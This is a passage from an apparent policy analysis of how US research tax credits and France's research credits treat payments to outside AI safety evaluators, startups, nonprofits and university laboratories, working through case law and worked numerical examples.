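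Free access, such as METR's at Anthropic, involves no payment and so creates no contract research expense.

### A London evaluator and a mixed contract

Section 41 excludes research conducted outside the United States and its territories. According to the 1981 committee report, the test is where the experiments actually take place, so the evaluator's nationality is irrelevant. A developer that pays $10 million to a London company gets no credit if the company's staff do all the work in London, but the fee can count if they do it at the developer's offices in San Francisco.

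The location of remote testing is harder to determine. A researcher in London may send thousands of prompts to a model running on servers in Oregon. When a scientist works partly in a US laboratory and partly at a test station in Antarctica, the regulation divides the scientist's wages according to where the scientist performs the services. By analogy, the London researcher's work is probably foreign, although a developer could argue that the experiment happens on the servers in Oregon.

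The developer may lose more from a delayed deduction than from the lost credit. Companies can deduct domestic research at once but must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years. The total tax saving on $10 million is still $2.1 million, but at the 6.82 percent interest rate used earlier, the delay reduces its value by over $0.7 million in year-1 dollars, compared with about $0.51 million for the lost credit.

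That is a substantial penalty for choosing a foreign evaluator, and it has little to do with the quality of the evaluation. The orphan drug credit normally excludes foreign testing but allows it when there are too few suitable patients in the United States, provided that a US person or someone unrelated to the drug company does the testing. Congress could make a similar exception for foreign AI evaluators with expertise that developers can't find in the United States, though a shortage of experts would be harder to verify than a shortage of patients.

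Many real contracts would combine work that counts with work that doesn't. Suppose the evaluator has offices in London and San Francisco, and the developer divides its $10 million like this:

| Part of the contract | Payment | Amount that counts | First-year credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in San Francisco | $6m | $3.9m | $0.546m |
| Experiments in London | $2m | 0 | 0 |
| Review of how managers handle safety reports | $1m | 0 | 0 |
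| Bonus if a new automated test works | $1m | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $10m | $3.9m | $0.546m |

The lasting gain is $0.273 million, or 2.7 percent of the contract. The developer would find even that hard to defend with a single invoice for "evaluation services". It would need the evaluator to record what its staff did and where, and to price the management review separately from the experiments. This is routine bookkeeping for a large commercial evaluator, but it could take up a noticeable part of the fee for a small nonprofit that does occasional contract work.

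## When the evaluator claims the credit itself

An evaluation company pays tax too, and it probably spends most of its money on researchers' wages, which normally count as qualified research expenses. But under section 41(d)(4)(H) of the Internal Revenue Code, research doesn't qualify "to the extent" that another person or a government funds it "by any grant, contract, or otherwise". An early version of the 1981 bill would have excluded all research done for someone else. Congress narrowed the exclusion to funded research but didn't define funding.

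Treasury Regulation 1.41-4A(d), in the Code of Federal Regulations, supplies a definition that depends on two features of the contract:

- **Whether payment depends on success.** Money that the client owes only if the research succeeds isn't funding, because the client is buying a result.
- **Whether the researcher keeps substantial rights.** The researcher must be able to use the results without paying for that use. If it can't, the research is fully funded and the researcher can claim nothing.

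For a developer and an outside evaluator, this gives four combinations:

| When the developer owes the fee | Evaluator's rights in the results | What the evaluator can count | What the developer can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the outcome | Substantial | Its qualified expenses, less the fee | 65 percent of the fee |
| Whatever the outcome | None | Nothing | 65 percent of the fee |
| Only on success | Substantial | All its qualified expenses | Nothing |
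| Only on success | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The last column assumes that the developer meets the other conditions for payers, such as having a right to the results.

The regulation expressly provides for the case in which neither side can claim the credit. The developer cannot claim because it took no risk, and the evaluator cannot because it gained nothing it could use in its business. Each rule makes sense separately, but together they deny any credit to research that may be as risky and useful as any other. Suppose an evaluator spends an extra $8 million on wages to earn a $10 million fee that depends on success. If it has tax to pay and uses the alternative simplified credit, a clause letting it use the results would give it a first-year credit of $1.12 million.

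### Working out a partial claim

The regulation gives an example of a researcher that keeps its rights but gets a guaranteed fee. The client pays $120 whatever the outcome. The researcher spends $150: $100 on in-house research, $40 on outside researchers and $10 on overhead. The outside payments count at 65 percent, or $26, so $126 would qualify if nobody had funded the work.

By default, the researcher subtracts the whole fee from its qualified expenses, which leaves only $6. A more generous method assumes that the fee covered each kind of cost in proportion:

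- Share of costs that would qualify: $126 ÷ $150 = 84 percent
- Part of the fee to subtract: 84% × $120 = $100.80
- Amount the researcher can count: $126 − $100.80 = $25.20

To use the second method, the researcher must prove its total costs and show that they exceed the fee. Its otherwise qualified expenses must also exceed 65 percent of the fee. The researcher must then subtract at least 65 percent of the fee from those expenses.

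If the client instead guarantees $100 and pays the other $20 only for a useful product, the funding is just $100. The researcher then subtracts $84 and can count $42, even if it earns the $20.

The calculation applies to each project separately, so a profit on one contract doesn't cancel out a loss on another. But if an evaluator's guaranteed fee for a project is larger than its costs, it can't count any of those costs.

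### When payment depends on success

The leading case, the Federal Circuit's *Fairchild Industries v. United States* (1996), concerned a military training aircraft. Under a 1982 contract, Fairchild had to meet more than 1,000 pages of technical specifications, and the Air Force owed money only for work it had accepted. The Air Force could reject bad work, pay less for it, or make Fairchild correct it at the company's expense. It advanced cash during the work, but Fairchild had no right to keep an advance for an item the Air Force didn't accept.

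Fairchild spent $216.1 million on the development phase, and the Air Force eventually paid $120.6 million of that. The IRS therefore treated the same share of Fairchild's research expenses, 55.8 percent, as funded. A trial court agreed, partly because Fairchild had expected to be paid. The Federal Circuit reversed. It held that whether research is funded depends on who would bear the cost of failure under the contract, not on the likelihood of failure or the source of the cash. It also reasoned that a credit can't encourage research if the company learns whether it qualifies only after spending the money.

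Fairchild could therefore treat all of this research as its own, although the Air Force had paid for more than half of it. An evaluator with a similar contract could collect its full fee and still claim the credit on all its qualified expenses.

Few service contracts put this much risk on the researcher. Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Research Tax Credits* (2015) reproduces the appeal decision on Geosyntec's two cost-plus contracts. One, capped at just under $10 million, was for designing a landfill expansion in Delaware. The other, capped at $18,781, was for laboratory tests of a groundwater cleanup method.

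The small contract is the closer match to an AI evaluation. If competent tests had shown that the method didn't work, the client would still have had to pay for the tests and the report. The court concluded that the client was paying for research rather than a result, so Geosyntec couldn't claim the credit. Geosyntec argued that it could lose money if its costs went over the cap, but the court held that this risk depended on the cost of the work, not on whether the research succeeded. Geosyntec had won on its fixed-price contracts in the lower court, and a settlement gave it a refund of $255,575 for them. It had originally sought $1.68 million for all its contracts.

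But a fixed price doesn't guarantee the credit. In the Eighth Circuit's *Meyer, Borgman & Johnson, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2024), a structural engineering firm lost about $190,000 of credits on fixed-price design work. Its contracts required it to follow building codes and work with professional care, and clients approved many of the projects in phases. The court distinguished this "proper performance" from "successful performance", which requires meeting detailed measures of success. The firm also didn't point to any clause that required it to refund payments if it missed a specific target.

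System Technologies, an Indiana company that designs industrial painting and coating systems, did better in a 2025 Tax Court order, which rejected the IRS's argument about funding. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the company had claimed $99,304 for six systems. Its contracts offered customers only the repair or replacement of defective parts, which would not help if the company never delivered a system. In that case, Indiana law would entitle customers to a refund, so the court held that payment depended on successful research. The order left open whether the work met the other tests for qualified research.

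Together, these decisions make it easier for a developer to claim the credit for a fixed evaluation fee than the lower court's ruling in Geosyntec's case suggested. If an evaluator makes an ordinary promise to test a model competently, the developer probably bears the risk that the research fails.

### When the researcher keeps its rights

A researcher doesn't need exclusive rights to its research to claim the credit. In *Lockheed Martin Corporation v. United States* (2000), the Federal Circuit considered contracts for missiles, rockets and other military equipment that let the government use Lockheed Martin's technical data freely and give it to others. The company also had to repay a share of the government's development costs if it sold related products commercially.

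The court nevertheless found that Lockheed Martin had substantial rights because it could use the results in its own business without paying. The court treated the repayment as a way of sharing past costs, since the company owed nothing for using the technology. The government also cited export controls and secrecy laws, but the court refused to consider restrictions outside the contracts.

A contract that transfers everything to the client has the opposite result. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Grigsby* (2023), a construction company claimed $1.34 million in credits. Three of the four contracts the court examined gave the client ownership of the company's work. The company argued that it could still use the same construction methods elsewhere, but it couldn't identify any specific ones. The court found that the company had kept only experience, which the regulation treats as an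 incidental benefit.

### Smith v. Commissioner

The most detailed recent decision is the U.S. Tax Court's *Smith v. Commissioner*, issued on June 16, 2026. The taxpayers were the three partners of Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill Architecture, which designs very tall and energy-efficient buildings, and their spouses. The firm had reported about $4.2 million in research credits for 2008 to 2010 on 48 projects, and the two sides agreed to try six as samples. The IRS accepted that the work otherwise qualified as research, so the main dispute was about funding.

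All six contracts failed the success test. The results on rights varied:

| Project | Fixed fee | Who could use the work | Substantial rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrium City Tower, Dubai | About $298m | Firm needed the client's approval, but a later settlement left it the copyright | Yes |
| Kingdom Tower, Saudi Arabia | About $29m | Client owned the work; firm could use it only for this project | No |
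| Masdar headquarters, Abu Dhabi | $18.7m | Firm owned the documents but could not design a similar-looking building | Yes |
| Atrium City Masterplan, Dubai | $0.75m | Firm kept the copyright and licensed the work to the client | Yes |
| Plot 14, Dubai | $10.23m | Client owned the work; firm could use it only for this project | No |
| Plot R2, Dubai | $7.5m | Firm kept the copyright and licensed the work to the client | Yes |

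The partners compared their contracts to Fairchild's because clients had to approve each phase before the next could begin. But the contracts generally tied payment to invoices or the percentage of work completed, not approval. They required professional care but didn't specify in detail how to measure a design's success. Even the eight pages of requirements for the Kingdom Tower, meant to be the world's tallest building, described many items as recommendations.

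Five of the six projects were never completed, and settlements on four of them left the firm with less than its full fee. The court held that losing the chance to earn the rest was an ordinary business risk. The partners also tried to rely on foreign law, as System Technologies had relied on Indiana law. That failed because the contracts already provided adequate remedies, and the partners hadn't shown that foreign law would override them.

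On rights, the court relied partly on *Dynetics, Inc. and Subsidiaries v. United States* (2015), in which the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that a defence contractor had no substantial rights in its results because it needed the government's authorisation to use them. Lockheed Martin had also faced legal restrictions, but they came from outside its contracts. Security restrictions are common in AI evaluation, so their source matters. A secrecy law wouldn't by itself defeat an evaluator's claim, but a contract clause requiring the developer's permission to use the results could.

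The partners may claim partial credits on the four projects where the firm kept its rights, to the extent that its research expenses exceeded the payments it received. The court had too little evidence to calculate the amounts and didn't rule out that they could be zero. The amounts may depend largely on the partners' own pay, about $24.7 million of which the firm had counted as research wages for 2008. The court accepted their total compensation that year as reasonable. The parties must now extend the results for the six samples to the other 42 projects.

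#### The challenge to the regulation

The partners also challenged the regulation itself, citing *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Courts had previously accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but after *Loper Bright* they must find the best reading themselves. The partners argued that the statute mentions neither success nor substantial rights. In their view, research is funded only if someone has set aside a sum of money for a specific objective.

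The U.S. Tax Court rejected this for three reasons. First, *Loper Bright* left in force earlier decisions that upheld regulations, and the court read several research credit cases as decisions of that kind. Second, the court found the regulation persuasive because the Treasury had first proposed it in 1983, completed it in 1989 and kept to it since. Third, the court rejected the partners' definition and found that its own reading of the statute would help them less than the regulation does. It thought the exclusion could easily cover any research that receives financial support.

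The argument from precedent is the weakest of the three. Fairchild's case was about what the regulation meant, and neither side asked the appeals court to strike it down. The trial court in Lockheed Martin's case upheld the substantial rights test, but nobody raised that issue on appeal. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge*, an appeal in Smith would go to the Seventh Circuit, which could take a fresh view. But the partners would gain only if the court adopted a definition of funding more generous to them than the regulation's.

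The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reads the decision as part of a recent trend that sets a high bar for professional-services firms. That is right about the success test, but Smith is more favorable to these firms on the rights test, which the Masdar contract passed despite a real restriction on what the firm could design next.

### A fixed-fee evaluator with the right to publish

Suppose the developer pays a commercial evaluator $10 million whatever the tests find. The evaluator spends $12 million, with $10 million going to qualifying wages and $2 million to overhead, because it is also building tests it hopes to reuse. If it has substantial rights, the proportional method leaves it with $1.67 million of qualified research expenses. At 14 percent, that would earn a first-year credit of about $0.23 million, provided the spending is extra and the evaluator owes enough tax. The developer could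 still count $6.5 million of its payment and claim its $0.91 million credit.

If the contract gives the evaluator only the right to publish its findings, Smith doesn't settle whether that is enough. The original contract for Atrium City Tower allowed publication with the client's consent, but the court didn't rely on that clause because the firm wanted to do more than publish. The Masdar contract also allowed the firm to publish articles, but the court relied on the firm's ownership of the documents.

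The evaluator can argue that publishing is part of its business. A company that sells evaluations uses its findings when it publishes a report, builds later research on it and shows it to possible clients. The regulation requires a right to use the results but doesn't limit that use to manufacturing or sale.

The IRS could reply that a better reputation, like experience, is an incidental benefit. An evaluation's most valuable results may also be its test software, prompts and detailed scores, and a right to publish a summary wouldn't let the evaluator use those for another client. The IRS's argument seems stronger when the developer owns everything except the published report than when the evaluator can publish its methods and data in full.

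A commercial evaluator would have a weak claim under OpenAI's sample terms, which allow only non-commercial uses and include an approval clause. In Smith, the court repeated its earlier view that a researcher has no substantial rights if it needs permission to use its work and the client is free to refuse.

A safer contract would let the evaluator use its methods and results in its own business, including for other clients, without paying. It could still protect the developer's secrets. The Masdar contract barred the architects from copying the building's overall look but left them free to use the technology they had developed. An evaluator could agree not to reveal a model's inner workings but remain free to use the test it had designed.

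The evaluator would be most likely to earn a full credit if it accepted payment only on success. To convince the courts that payment depended on success, the contract would probably need detailed specifications and a right for the developer to reject the work and refuse to pay. Such a contract could suit an automated test that must catch a stated share of planted faults. It would be a bad way to commission an assessment of the developer's own model, because the developer could threaten to reject an unwelcome report and withhold $10 million, which could badly damage the evaluator's independence.

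### Startups and the payroll tax offset

A startup with no income tax to pay may be able to use its research credit against the employer's share of payroll taxes. Section 41(h) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the startup to have less than $5 million in revenue in the year of the claim and no revenue before the five-year period ending with that year. The startup can choose the offset for at most five years.

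A single $10 million evaluation fee, if it all counts as revenue in one year, would make the startup too large to qualify. The offset is more useful to a company with a few small contracts that also develops its own tests. Suppose it spends $2 million of its investors' money on wages to build a testing platform that no client has ordered. The investors bought shares rather than research, so the work should count as the startup's own. Under the regular credit, a young company with little revenue could earn 10 percent of that spending, or $200,000, and use it against payroll taxes as they fall due.

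A startup can't use the offset to avoid the funded research rules, because it must first have a research credit. If a developer pays a profitable fixed fee for the same $2 million of work, the startup has no credit to use for the offset. The current rules therefore favour evaluators that build tests at their own expense and sell them later. This probably helps those evaluators stay independent, because they can offer the same test to several developers.

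Free model use could shrink a startup's claim. For a researcher that keeps its rights, funding includes the market value of any property it receives for doing the research. If a developer gives a startup $1 million of model credits in return for an evaluation, the IRS could treat the credits as funding. It is unclear whether model access counts as property. If it does, the startup would lose part of its claim, and the developer would gain no contract research expense.

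When the startup files its tax return, it may not yet know how much of its research someone else will fund. It must then treat the work as fully funded and amend the return later. This could happen if a developer agreed to reimburse 80 percent of the costs of a project that ran into the next year. The delay in receiving the credit matters more to a startup short of cash than to a large developer.

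### Nonprofit evaluators

A nonprofit evaluator normally cannot benefit from an income tax credit because it owes no income tax on its charitable work. Section 41(h) also excludes tax-exempt organisations from the payroll tax offset, even though they generally pay payroll taxes on their employees' wages. If a nonprofit and a startup employed the same number of researchers to build the same test, only the startup could get a credit.

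This doesn't affect the developer's claim. If the developer hires a nonprofit for $10 million and owes the fee whatever the outcome, it can still count the usual $6.5 million.

If a developer paid a nonprofit only on success, the credit would be wasted, because the developer couldn't claim it and the nonprofit would have no use for it, even if it kept full rights. A guaranteed fee to a nonprofit is therefore better for tax as well as for independence. The nonprofit can't keep any of the developer's $0.91 million directly, but it could ask for a higher fee because the credit makes its work cheaper for the developer.

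### Double claims and unclaimed credits

When the fee is guaranteed and both sides have rights in the results, the developer and a commercial evaluator can both claim for the same project. This doesn't mean that they count the same expenses twice. If *F* is the fee and *Q* is the evaluator's otherwise qualified expenses, the developer counts 0.65*F* and the evaluator must subtract at least 0.65*F* from *Q*. So, whenever both can claim:

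combined amount ≤ 0.65*F* + (*Q* − 0.65*F*) = *Q*

In the regulation's example, the client can count $78 and the researcher $25.20. Their total of $103.20 is well below the $126 the researcher could have counted if it had paid for everything itself. The minimum subtraction of 65 percent prevents double counting, though it can look arbitrary from the researcher's side.

This protection works only if both companies read the contract the same way. Suppose a fixed-price contract has some acceptance tests but no clear right to withhold payment. The developer might claim the credit, arguing that it owed the fee regardless of success, while the evaluator also claimed it, arguing that payment depended on success. With a $10 million fee and $8 million of qualifying wages, the developer's first-year credit would be $0.91 million and the evaluator's $1.12 million, a total of $2.03 million.

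Only one of those positions can be right, but the regulation doesn't require the companies to agree on who will claim the credit or to compare their tax returns. A new credit for evaluation could largely solve this by requiring the contract to name the claimant and both companies to report the same contract number.

Unclaimed credits are harder to fix because they often result from who the payer is. A foreign client that owes no US tax has no use for the credit, and a US researcher that gives such a client all its rights to the research can't claim it either. The same is true when a government agency or charitable foundation pays for an evaluation. If a foundation gives a commercial evaluator a $10 million grant that covers the full cost of studying AI models, the grant counts as funding and nobody gets a credit. If a profitable developer pays $10 million for the same experiments to improve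 its model, it can get $0.91 million. The research credit subsidises evaluation when the company being evaluated pays for it, but not when a more independent funder does.

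## Funding a university laboratory in the United States and France

A developer can get a larger research credit by paying its $10 million to a US university than by hiring an evaluation company, or even by paying its own researchers' wages. To do so, it would claim the basic research credit in section 41(e) of the Internal Revenue Code, which few companies use. France has subsidised payments to laboratories more heavily, first by counting payments to public bodies twice and then through a separate credit with stricter conditions.

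### What counts as a basic research payment

A payment qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A corporation pays it in cash. Partnerships and S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their profits, can't make qualifying payments.
- The corporation and the recipient have a written agreement.
- The money is for basic research, meaning "original investigation for the advancement of scientific knowledge not having a specific commercial objective".
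- The research takes place in the United States.
- The research is not in the social sciences, arts or humanities.
- The recipient is a qualified organisation and does the research itself, unless it is one of two kinds of grant-making body.

Section 41(e) doesn't require the developer to have any right to the results, whereas the ordinary rules for contract research require at least a nonexclusive right. The House Ways and Means Committee's *American Research and Competitiveness Act of 2015* (2015), a report on a bill to simplify the research credit, describes the eligible payments as including grants and contributions. A university can therefore keep its discoveries, publish them without asking the developer and share them with the developer's rivals.

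A developer that pays for three years of basic research in advance can count the whole payment in the first year, but it can count an evaluator's fee only as the evaluator does the work. A developer that hasn't yet started selling anything can also count basic research payments, though not ordinary contract research.

The credit allows the university to be independent, but the law doesn't require independence or publication. An agreement that let the developer block publication could still qualify, provided the research had no specific commercial objective.

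### Which AI safety organisations qualify

The Code lists four kinds of qualified organisation:

| Kind of organisation | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| University or college | Institution of higher education with charitable status |
| Scientific research organisation | Charity that primarily conducts scientific research and is not a private foundation |
| Research-promoting organisation | Charity or business association that primarily promotes university research under written agreements, and passes on substantially all its funds, or substantially all the basic research payments it receives, to universities |
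| Older grant organisation | Charity that a body founded before July 10, 1981 set up and maintains only to fund basic research at universities |

University laboratories are the clearest fit for the basic research credit. The developer would need to make its agreement with the university, because a payment to a professor or graduate student personally wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were open to individual researchers as well as institutions, so a company running a similar programme could claim the credit on only some of its grants. It would also be a problem if the university passed part of the money to a commercial evaluator, because the university wouldn't be doing that part of the research itself.

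Nonprofit laboratories can qualify as scientific research organisations. Transluce looks like a good candidate if it has the right tax status. Epoch AI is harder to classify because, under the Code, status depends on what an organisation primarily does. Building a mathematics benchmark looks like computer science, but some of Epoch AI's work on trends in AI is closer to economics. A nonprofit that mostly advises governments or trains new researchers probably wouldn't qualify, even if it had a small technical team. Companies such as Irregular and Goodfire can't qualify, even if their work is scientific.

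The bar on private foundations excludes some nonprofits whose research would otherwise qualify. Broadly, a US charity is a private foundation unless it is a university or similar institution, or draws enough of its support from the public. A research institute that gets nearly all its money from one donor may therefore be a private foundation. A very large gift from one developer could also make a small nonprofit a private foundation, although the rules look at several years of support and allow for unusual grants. A developer should check a laboratory's status before promising it $10 million.

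Most funds that make grants for AI safety would have trouble qualifying. A fund that also supports nonprofits and independent researchers doesn't pass on substantially all its money to universities. It could keep developers' payments separate and give those only to universities, but it would still have to show that its main purpose is to promote university research. A new fund can qualify under the fourth category only if a charity founded before July 1981 sets it up and maintains it.

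The restriction is reasonable if Congress wants to support university science, but it suits AI safety poorly because some of the field's best-known research groups are small nonprofits that receive much of their money through intermediaries.

### What the $10 million earns

For a developer founded after 1983, the base amount is half of the current year's payments. If the developer pays a university $10 million, it receives a credit of 20 percent of the $5 million above the base, or $1 million.

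The other $5 million counts as contract research and goes into the developer's main research credit. The payment doesn't need to meet the usual requirement that the research aim at a better product. Whether 65 or 100 percent of the payment counts is less clear.

In 1994, the IRS told companies claiming the research credit to include 65 percent of their basic research payments. In its December 2025 instructions, it tells them to include 100 percent of payments to a university, 75 percent of payments to a research consortium and 65 percent of the rest. The IRS cites a part of section 41 for the 100 percent figure, but that part applies only to energy research. The instructions state this limit correctly for ordinary contract payments but omit it for basic research payments, which looks like a drafting mistake.

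A developer could make a better argument for 100 percent from the Code itself. Section 41 defines a contract research expense as 65 percent of a payment, so the reduction to 65 percent is already part of the term. Section 41(e) treats the whole below-base portion as contract research expenses, which, read literally, would count all $5 million. The IRS's older reading is more natural, since Congress had little reason to treat this half of the payment better than other contract research, but the wording is open to dispute.

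At 65 percent, $3.25 million enters the main credit and earns $0.455 million in the first year. At 100 percent, the figure would be $0.7 million. The cautious total is therefore:

$1 million + $0.455 million = $1.455 million

The developer also keeps more of this credit in later years. It eventually loses half of the $0.455 million, as it does with other spending in the main credit. But it keeps the whole $1 million, because the base for the basic research credit depends on this year's payments and the other $5 million is not counted in the main credit's average.

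| Use of the $10 million | First-year credit | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of the developer's researchers | $1.4m | $0.7m |
| Fee to an evaluation company | $0.91m | $0.455m |
| Basic research at a university | $1.455m | $1.228m |

A developer that pays a university $10 million every year gets a long-run subsidy of about 12.3 percent, compared with 7 percent for in-house wages and 4.55 percent for an evaluator's fee. The US tax system therefore already favours safety research at universities, although the 65 percent rule alone would suggest the opposite.

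Because the base is always half of the current payment, the 20 percent credit works like a flat 10 percent credit and does not limit the subsidy to additional spending. A developer that has paid the same university $10 million a year for a decade gets as much from the basic research credit as one that has just started paying that amount.

### Older companies and relabelled gifts

The half-payment floor doesn't apply to companies that already existed in the early 1980s. Their base starts with 1 percent of their average annual research expenses in a fixed period, generally 1981 to 1983, with no adjustment for inflation. (A second measure, based on their university payments in those years, applies if it is higher.) This can help or hurt them:

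- A company that averaged $100 million of research expenses in that period has a base of $1 million. On a $10 million payment, it earns $1.8 million at the 20 percent rate.
- A company that averaged $1 billion has a base of $10 million. It earns nothing at the 20 percent rate, although the whole payment goes into its main credit as contract research.

It is hard to see why a company's research budget in 1982 should decide its subsidy for AI research today.

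Older companies must also add a **maintenance-of-effort amount** to the base. Congress worried that companies would relabel their ordinary gifts to universities as research payments and claim a credit. If a company's other charitable gifts to universities this year fall below its inflation-adjusted average for the fixed period, it adds the difference to the base.

Suppose an older company used to give universities $3 million a year in today's money with no research agreement, and now pays them the same amount under written research agreements instead. The maintenance-of-effort rule adds $3 million to its base, so the new payments earn no credit at the 20 percent rate.

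The rule doesn't restrain a developer founded after 1983, because it made no gifts in the fixed period and its shortfall is always zero. If such a developer already gives a university laboratory $10 million a year, it could replace the gift with a research agreement for the same work and claim a first-year credit of $1.455 million, even though the laboratory would get no more money. The leading AI companies founded in this century are all free to do this, so a new credit that copied the rule would need a recent comparison period. The new credit should also count gifts to nonprofit laboratories, which the current rule doesn't.

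### Hard cases for AI safety research

#### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it runs. Suppose a developer funds a university to study how language models represent false statements. The developer hopes the findings will help it build more honest products, but every other developer might hope the same. This looks like basic research, because a general hope that science will be useful, which most companies have when they fund research, is not a *specific* commercial objective.

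A claim for an agreement to find out why the developer's next model gives false answers, and to fix the problem before release, is much more likely to fail. The developer could then try to claim the payment as ordinary contract research, which would earn a first-year credit of $0.91 million. It would need a right to the results and evidence that the work was meant to produce a better product, but that evidence would weaken the first claim.

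The hardest projects fall between these two. A laboratory might study a general question using the developer's unreleased model because no other model clearly shows the relevant behaviour. Using one company's model shouldn't by itself make the research commercial, any more than using one company's microscope would. An exclusive licence to the resulting software would be stronger evidence of a commercial aim. The parties would benefit from stating the scientific question in the agreement and letting the university publish the general findings.

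The basic research credit can support the science behind evaluation but not much of the routine work. Inventing a better way to detect whether models recognise that they are being tested could advance scientific knowledge, but running an established test on one more model probably wouldn't, even if the public badly needed the result.

#### AI governance

Research on how governments and companies should control AI often belongs to law, economics or political science, and so may not qualify for the research credit. A $10 million grant for a study of liability for AI accidents, for example, would earn no credit under either the basic-research rules or the ordinary ones. Research on detecting secret training runs from a data centre's power use would be engineering or computer science, so it could qualify, even if the results were mainly useful for enforcing a treaty.

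Many university centres do both technical and legal research. If a developer pays $6 million for technical research and $4 million for legal research, only the $6 million is a basic research payment. Half of it earns a 20 percent credit, or $0.6 million, and the other half adds $0.273 million through the main credit, for a first-year total of $0.873 million. The university would need separate budgets for the two projects.

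OpenAI's nonprofit arm funded a Duke University project that is harder to classify, on whether AI can predict people's moral judgements. Training and testing the model is computer science, surveying people's judgements is social science, and deciding what makes a judgement moral is philosophy. No budget could separate these neatly, because the technical work depends on the other two. Congress may have had good reasons to keep market surveys and literary criticism out of a technology credit, but AI safety often depends on how people behave. An AI safety credit should probably define eligible work by the risk it addresses instead of by academic department.

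#### Donated computing

A developer that gives the laboratory $10 million worth of computing and no cash earns no basic research credit. Requiring cash avoids having to value the computing.

If a developer pays a laboratory $10 million in cash, the full payment can count toward the credit even if the laboratory spends it on computing from an unrelated cloud company. This is more generous than the rule for the developer's own research, which excludes the cost of chips the developer owns. Cash also lets the laboratory choose its supplier. If the laboratory bought computing from the developer that paid it, the money would return to the developer, and the payment would look much more like a donation in kind.

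#### Unrestricted gifts

A gift that a university may spend on anything isn't a payment for basic research, so the developer can claim only a charitable deduction, worth up to $2.1 million on a $10 million gift. For tax years beginning after 2025, the 2025 tax act lets a corporation deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that exceeds 1 percent of its taxable income, and an older limit of 10 percent still applies. A developer with $1 billion of taxable income and no other gifts would get no deduction for the $10 million.

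This gives developers a strong reason to replace gifts with research agreements. The change is harmless if the agreement merely describes work the laboratory already wanted to do. But unrestricted money lets a university hire people before it knows exactly what they will study, and gives the donor less control over the subject. A tax rule that rewards detailed agreements may slightly reduce the independence that makes university research valuable.

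### Why so few companies use the credit

Companies have made very little use of the basic research credit. Kim analysed corporate tax returns for the IRS in *The Credit for Increasing Research Activities*. In 2004, corporations that filled in the regular credit's part of the form reported $161.6 million of basic research payments, compared with $84 billion of qualified research expenses. Even if all those payments had qualified for the full 20 percent credit, it would have been only $32 million, compared with $5.55 billion for the whole research credit that year.

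The actual amount was lower, because these companies also reported base amounts totalling $166.8 million, slightly more than their payments. Manufacturers reported $104.8 million of payments and $132.5 million of base amounts, which suggests that many payments earned little or nothing at the 20 percent rate. The information sector, which includes software publishers, reported $11.1 million of payments, a total that one $10 million agreement with a university would nearly have matched.

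These figures are old and may not describe AI developers. The newest IRS research credit table is for 2014, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Guenther confirmed in 2022 that companies still used the basic research credit much less than the two main credits, and inferred that this credit had little influence on research spending.

According to Guenther, companies funded nearly 33 percent of basic research in the United States in 2019, compared with 41 percent for the federal government. But research that a company does in its own laboratories doesn't count toward this credit. When companies hire universities, they often have a product in mind, and such projects fit the ordinary rules better. The credit's complexity probably deters some companies too. An older company needs records from the early 1980s, and a company with only a few small university grants may not think the credit worth the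 effort.

Low use suggests that a generous rate isn't enough if companies find the conditions confusing or have never heard of the credit. It doesn't prove that the credit is a bad incentive for AI developers. Safety research raises unusually many questions that matter to a company but have no specific commercial objective, and one large grant could easily justify a tax lawyer's fee.

#### The 2015 House bill

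In May 2015 the House passed H.R. 880, which would have simplified the calculation (Congressional Research Service 2015). The bill would have kept the 20 percent rate but changed the base to half of the company's average basic research payments over the previous three years. It would also have raised the alternative simplified credit from 14 to 20 percent. According to the House Ways and Means Committee, the whole bill would have cost about $182 billion over 2015 to 2025. In December 2015 Congress made the research credit permanent but left the old base for basic research in place.

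For a developer with no earlier basic research payments, the bill would have had these effects:

| | Current rules | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| First-year credit on a single $10m payment | $1.455m | $2m |
| First-year credit if it pays $10m every year | $1.455m | $2m |
| Long-run annual credit if it pays $10m every year | $1.228m | $1m |

The last row assumes that the half of the payment below the base receives no credit under other provisions. The bill would have removed the rule that automatically treats that half as contract research, although some of it might have qualified under the ordinary rules.

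The new base would have been a big improvement for older companies, which could have thrown away their records from the 1980s. But it would have rewarded a single large grant more than steady support. This is a disadvantage for AI safety because laboratories need steady support to keep researchers and equipment.

The bill would also have abolished the maintenance-of-effort rule without replacing it. A developer that relabelled a long-standing gift as a basic research payment would have had no such payments on record for the previous three years, so its base would have been zero and its first-year credit $2 million. A better version would have calculated the average from all recent support for universities, including unrestricted gifts.

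### France's double count

France has had a research tax credit, the *crédit d'impôt recherche*, since 1983. According to Leyton's *Guide pratique du CIR 2024* (2024), it covers 30 percent of a company's eligible research spending, and since 2008 it has applied to all of that spending instead of only to increases. The rate falls to 5 percent on spending above €100 million a year.

For years, a company in France that hired a public research body, such as a university, could count the payment twice toward its eligible spending. At the 30 percent rate, a €1 million contract earned a credit of €600,000, compared with €300,000 for the same contract with a private research company. The American rule generally counts only 65 percent of a payment for contract research.

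The double count had limits. The tax authority's official guidance for 2017 to 2021, BOFiP (2017), capped the amount of outsourced research that a company could count and required private research bodies to have government approval. Approval still matters for outside researchers, and the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Guide du crédit d'impôt recherche* (2025) explains how to apply and what the ministry's officials and scientific experts look for. The US research credit has no list of approved researchers, so an American developer decides for itself whether a laboratory qualifies, and the IRS may disagree in an audit years later.

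France ended the double count in 2022, mainly because of concern that it conflicted with European Union rules on state aid. Payments to public bodies now count once in the ordinary credit, as payments to approved private ones do. France also introduced a separate credit that year for companies that do research jointly with a laboratory.

### The collaborative research credit

The new credit, known as CICo, is worth 40 percent of what research organisations charge a company under a collaboration contract, or 50 percent for small and medium-sized companies. A company can count up to €6 million of these charges a year toward the credit. The rules are in Article 244 quater B bis of the French tax code, which French Business Law reproduces.

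A large developer that already spends more than €100 million a year on research gets only 5 percent on an extra euro under the ordinary credit, but it can get 40 percent under CICo's separate rate.

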